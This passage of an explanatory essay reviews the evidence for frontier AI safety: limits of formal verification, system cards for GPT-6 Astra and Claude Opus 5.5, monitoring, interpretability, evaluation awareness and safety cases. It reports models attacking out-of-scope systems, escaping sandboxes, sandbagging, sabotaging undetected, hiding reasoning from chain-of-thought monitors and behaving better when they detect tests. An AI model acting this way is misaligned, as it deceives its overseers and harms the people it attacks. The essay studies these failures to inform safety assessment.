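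Some of the early application projects have produced results. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a method for coordinating large numbers of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady a grid's frequency by limiting the power their chips use. These are useful steps towards a world model, but none is an AI controller with a proven limit on harm.

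ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI development and the unwillingness of others to hold back, so the change does not show that such a controller is impossible. It does show a weakness in the original plan, which is that a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it. If a company releases a powerful model without one, much of the benefit is lost. A law that placed the burden of proof on every developer would address this, but ARIA cannot pass laws.

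### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive strong guarantees. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He expects guarantees to cover, at most, rough approximations over short periods.

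A rough approximation over one day may be enough for the power grid. Dickson's objection is much stronger in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens. Engineers could prove that a machine cannot make any sequence on a list, but proving that all other sequences are harmless would require predicting disease from DNA. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but does not think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He also expects that developers who gave up general AI for verified tools could not compete.

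Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but more accurate. Second, an AI system could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans only if the world were fairly predictable, and people could then model that world too. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down.

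The second answer is the least convincing. An AI system wouldn't need a complete model of its surroundings to succeed, because it could adjust its plan as it went along. It would also need only one route to work, whereas the proof has to cover them all. The third answer is right, and it gives regulators assumptions to check, as a nuclear risk assessment does, but those assumptions could still be false.

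Critics also raise the *halting problem*, the mathematical result that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. Similar results apply to most questions about what programs do. In a reply posted under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro stresses that people should design their systems so that their safety can be verified. A checker can reject any program that arrives without a proof, so it never has to decide the impossible cases. Like Russell's demand for AI that engineers can analyse, this approach would require developers to give up today's frontier models. Omohundro accepts that the transition to provably safe replacements could involve great hardship and loss of life.

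A related objection is that in a complicated environment, researchers can either prove very little or prove a lot from false assumptions. One defence is to work out how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails. For example, if the grid stays safe as long as the batteries respond within two seconds, and tests show that they respond within one, the batteries can be somewhat slower than they were in tests without making the grid unsafe.

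Margins of this kind help only with assumptions someone has identified. Suppose engineers in the 1930s had proved that a bridge would withstand any outside force below a certain strength, whatever its frequency. The proof would have covered resonance even if the engineers had never heard of it. But the proof would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because in flutter the force of the air grows as the deck twists further and soon exceeds any fixed limit.

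Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that mathematical guarantees do not carry over from test conditions to real ones. He says this is why nobody can get a solid statistical guarantee for a space probe, and he expects a superintelligent AI to be a harder case. His point is decisive against guarantees that assume real use will resemble the tests. The 2024 proposal is meant to avoid that assumption by proving a result for every situation in the world model, but a situation missing from the model is just as dangerous as one missing from the tests.

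He exaggerates when he says that no aerospace engineer has ever suggested that a mathematical guarantee could apply. In 1997 NASA researchers used formal methods to check part of the software for Deep Space 1, a probe that tested an autonomous controller, and found five faults. Two years later, the controller froze in flight because of the same kind of fault in code they had not checked.

The defenders' best answer is that much of the benefit does not require a model of everything. Dalrymple looked for tasks that scientists already understand, that do not depend on tiny differences in starting conditions, and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. Balancing an electricity grid fits this description. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the examples of computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted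 area or after a certain time.

Some of these measures would help even against an AI system that nobody had verified. In 2025 Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. If the proof and its assumptions held, no attacker could break through the firewall's software, however intelligent. An attacker could still phone an engineer at the power company and persuade them to open a connection, and no current world model is good enough to prove that the engineer would refuse.

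## The safety evidence for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so developers test their models and publish the results. They usually do this in a *system card*, a document describing a model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Both companies had admitted in July that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so they had good reason to test for that kind of behaviour.

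### What the companies claim and who checked

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is too weak to do harm, so it argues instead that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that monitoring and other safeguards will catch much of what goes wrong.

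Anthropic relies more on what its model can't do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company judges that the model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but not a new kind. It also says the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

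That rating was better in July, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a "very low" rating for the company's most capable public model at the time. By 1 September the rating was "low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cyber tests. Anthropic did not attach a number to either rating, so they can't be compared with a reactor's limit.

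Outside organisations checked only some of this evidence. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. It had two outside organisations test Opus 5.5. These were Frontier Design and METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to run capability tests on five tasks. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, or whether AI had already done so. It did not assess the model's alignment, so its work is not evidence for the "low" rating. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

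The claim that METR did check may now hold only by a small margin. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's November models, cites a later METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

The most important outside result for Astra is unfavourable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were out of bounds. But OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

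Both results can be right. Most coding tasks offer little opportunity for an attack, and carrying out an attack takes skill as well as willingness. A more skilled model may therefore misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

Outside testers also need the developer's permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

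### Behavioural tests and red-teaming

In a behavioural test, testers put the model in a situation and record what it does. Developers increasingly automate this by having one AI model invent the situation and play the user while another scores the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated audit, which covers roughly 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). InfoCity's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) relays a claim that the model tried to leave its isolated environment about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

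In *red-teaming*, people or programs search for ways to make a model fail. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, and Anthropic reports that it found none of critical severity for Opus 5.5. The strength of that evidence depends on how skilled the attackers were and how much time they had.

These methods find problems, and the companies publish some that are probably unwelcome. When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access.

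It is much harder to draw a conclusion from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a developer runs a million trials without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate could still be 3 in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that allows up to

1,000,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 3,000 failures a day

This also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Test designers choose difficult situations, so a model may misbehave more often in an audit than with ordinary users, but nobody knows how much more.

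Comparisons between models avoid some of this difficulty but have their own. OpenAI's figure for Astra counts flags, which depend on how much misbehaviour the monitor detects as well as how much occurs. If a monitor detects 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Sol will receive twice as many flags even if both models misbehave equally often. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so this is a realistic concern wherever the monitor relies on that reasoning. OpenAI could test for it by planting the same misbehaviour in both models' records and measuring how much the monitor detects in each.

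### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do.

This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release, even when that would cost the company money and embarrass it. It also shows the risk of relying on a model's predecessor. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol in this respect.

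OpenAI chose the test, set the pass mark and made the decision. If it had released the model anyway, no one could have stopped it on the basis of the test result alone, whereas an aircraft maker that fails a certification test can't sell the aircraft.

A failed test also creates a temptation to keep retraining the model until it passes. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries ten unsafe versions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one passes is

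1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests from the people who train the model. They can also require an explanation of why the earlier version failed, as crash investigators do, before accepting that a later one is fixed.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*, and a monitor, typically another AI model, can check it for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring works because a model solving a long problem has to keep track of intermediate results in this text, much as a person does on paper. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on chains of thought.

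In 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. One weakness is that the text can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into exam questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Training can make this worse. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

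The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect Astra's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI measured this both under ordinary conditions and while encouraging the model to evade its monitors. Forkast reports that Astra can obey instructions about what its reasoning should look like 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for Sol. A model with this ability could also use it to mislead a monitor.

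When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test, without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the danger may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, but OpenAI could have missed well-hidden messages.

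Undetected sandbagging weakens other evidence too. A developer that concludes from a low score that a model can't help make a new biological weapon is assuming that the model tried. OpenAI had told Astra to underperform, so the result shows only what Astra can do when asked. OpenAI takes the trend seriously and says developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

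The network's design may also affect how much of a model's reasoning can be monitored. A standard language model passes data through its layers once for each word it writes. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes Astra as a *looped* model, which runs data through some of its layers several times before writing the next word. More of the calculation can then happen where no monitor can read it. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

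Anthropic has seen some of the same signs in Mythos 5.1, which was among the best models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI has extended monitoring to every use of Astra in which the model operates tools, so it is relying more on monitoring while its own tests show that monitoring is getting weaker.

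### Looking inside the network

An *interpretability audit* looks for warning signs in the network's internal activity, which might reveal something the model has not written down. In one common method, researchers collect the activity while the model reads true and false statements, and train a simple formula called a *probe* to tell them apart:

*s* = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*

Here *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the outputs of units in the network, and the probe's training sets the numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and *c*. A high score *s* might suggest that the model represents a statement as false. If the model still makes the statement to a user, it may be lying.

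Sam Marks, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues tested such audits in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is some of the best evidence that outside auditors need more access than an ordinary customer has.

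The experiment was easier than a real audit in one important way, because the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is, and has to decide when to stop looking. A probe can also respond to the wrong thing. If all the false statements in its training examples are about geography, it may have learned to recognise geography rather than falsehood.

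Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the use of interpretability tools in the model's alignment assessment. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1 to check how reliable its other tests were. For now, such tools work best as a check on other evidence. If they reveal signs of deception in a model that behaves well, the developer has a reason to investigate, but the tools may also miss deception that is present.

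### Estimating what a model does once in a billion

Developers usually can't run enough tests to see a very rare failure, so Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict such failures from smaller samples in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A request that almost never produces a harmful answer still has a small probability of doing so. For a specific answer, they could calculate this probability directly from the network's output, without waiting for the model to give it.

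The method works like this. The researchers take a sample of requests, calculate the probability of the harmful answer for each one, and look at the highest values. As the number of requests *n* grows, the highest probability *p* tends to rise in a regular way, roughly

−ln *p* ≈ *c* *n*^(−*k*)

where the researchers estimate *c* and *k* from their sample. Suppose the worst of 1,000 requests produces the harmful answer 1 time in a billion, and the worst of 100,000 does so 1 time in a million. The left side of the formula has then fallen by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. If it falls by a third again with every hundredfold increase in requests, the worst of 10 million requests will succeed 1 time in 10,000, and the worst of a billion about 1 time in 460. A model that looked extremely safe in testing would then fail regularly for somebody.

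Jones and colleagues could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they sampled. Their method improves on the 3/*n* rule because it uses information from tests in which the model did nothing wrong.

The method still assumes that future requests come from the same source as the sample, but an attacker does not pick requests at random. It would also miss a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular signal, such as the year 2024 in Hubinger's experiment, if no sampled request came close to that signal. A model might also choose to misbehave very rarely. If it did so once in 10 million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks would have only a 1% chance of catching it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could deliberately take an action at a very low rate.

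### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods are less reliable if the model behaves differently when tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

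Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, studied the consequences with OpenAI the same year. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. The rate of these actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model remarked more often that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions. When they removed such remarks, it took more. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the tests.

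The researchers also looked at a separate OpenAI training run meant to improve a model's abilities, with no safety training. Between an early and a later stage of that run, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. Nobody had trained the model to look for tests, so developers can't prevent this behavior simply by not training for it.

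Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, said that it seemed to be in a test in about 13% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. In early 2026 Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no gross misbehaviour. But the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo declined to draw a conclusion about its alignment without much more work.

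The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw. If the tests would reveal such a flaw 80% of the time, and a sound model always passes, then after a pass the chance of a flaw is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If a flawed model usually recognises the tests and behaves itself, so that they reveal the flaw only 20% of the time, the result is

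(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

The developer has seen the same clean results in both cases. Mythos 5 had made the opposite mistake when it took the real internet for a simulation. Obviously artificial tests may therefore also teach a model that its actions have no consequences.

Developers can make their tests more realistic, for example by copying real work. Anthropic based some of its scenarios for Opus 5.5 on actual incidents, and OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks. Developers can also suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, but they have to find all of it. A model that stops mentioning tests may still notice them. This will be harder for OpenAI to check in Astra, whose reasoning is harder to read.

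### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Since every method has a different weakness, developers need to explain how the results fit together. A safety case does this by connecting a precise claim to an argument, and each step of the argument to evidence. Here is a short one for a coding agent on trial at a company:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | During a three-month trial, the agent will not cause the permanent loss of the company's customer records. |
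| Argument | The agent cannot reach the backup copy. A monitor blocks mass deletions until an employee approves them. If the working copy is lost anyway, staff can restore it from the backup. |
| Evidence | An outside team with the agent's passwords failed to reach the backup. The monitor blocked 1,990 of 2,000 planted deletions. Staff restored all the records in a rehearsal. |
| Remaining doubts | The agent might persuade an employee to give it access to the backup. It might corrupt the records slowly, so that the backup also fills with errors. |

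The claim is narrow enough to check, and the argument relies mostly on equipment that engineers understand. The company can use the doubts to decide what to test next.

Anthropic has published something similar for whole models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argued, among other things, that the model could not undermine Anthropic's assessment of it. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act secretly, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It lists evaluation awareness among the reasons the assessment might be wrong.

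Readers can dispute this argument much more easily than a page of test scores. The "very unlikely" claim rests on four supporting claims, which the report rates as "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way the current models were trained, and the alignment tests. Weaker evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion, but only if it would not all be wrong for the same reason. If several generations of models have recognised when they were being tested, both the record of the earlier models and the tests of the current ones may be misleading for that reason.

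Outside readers have made related complaints. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on an earlier model, praises Anthropic for being thorough and candid but argues that the card's reassurances in places go further than its evidence. It does not claim that the model is unsafe. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating for the November models, but he thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He wants to know what result on the biological tests would have changed the decision, a question that an engineer applying a bridge code can answer before starting the calculation.

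### What safety engineers would add

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by specialists in safety assurance, criticises AI researchers for adopting safety cases without enough of the practice that makes them work in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. In those industries, engineers usually start by listing what could go wrong and develop the safety case along with the design, so they can still change the product if the argument is weak. They also update the safety case after the product enters service. An AI company that writes its safety case after training can add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release, but it can't easily change a part of the network that makes the argument fail.

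One established way to list what could go wrong is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with colleagues. It suits AI because it does not assume that accidents start with a broken part. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, and then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe:

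1. Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
2. Somebody takes it when it does harm.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The analyst then works out what could lead to each of these. For example, OpenAI allegedly failed to pause the test after the June alert, and its pause after the July outage was too short. An analyst could have asked in advance who had the authority to pause the test, what information they would have, and what would make them restart too early.

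Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI in 2025. He started with an existing outline of a safety case in which a company relies on monitoring and other controls to prevent its own AI agents from doing harm, and used STPA to list unsafe control actions and some of their possible causes. The method gives a developer a systematic list of hazards but not their probabilities. It also depends on the diagram of the system, and a diagram of OpenAI's tests drawn in June would probably not have included the agents' secret message board.

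Even a thorough safety case needs a reader who can reject it or at least check its evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors verify companies' safety and security claims using secure access to confidential information. It defines four assurance levels, ranging from the lowest, an audit of limited duration, to the highest, continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating an audit's level would prevent a company from presenting ten days of access as a full inspection.

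METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what such auditors might examine: the developer's internal incidents, whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's check of Opus 5.5 covered only the effect on research speed.

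OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends safety cases from the finished product to training. The year's incidents support this, since OpenAI's agents escaped during both testing and training, and a safety case completed just before release would have come too late for either. But a model changes throughout training, so evidence about its weights on Monday may not apply on Friday. The company would have to repeat its tests as training went on and decide beforehand which results would make it stop.

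The law now requires some of this disclosure but very little proof of safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general models there to evaluate them, including by red-teaming, to reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. Its voluntary code of practice asks for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Neither law requires a licence before release or a full safety case like a nuclear operator's, and neither sets a numerical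 limit on the risk of losing control. Developers can still choose whether to give auditors the deep access that Brundage and colleagues propose, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily.
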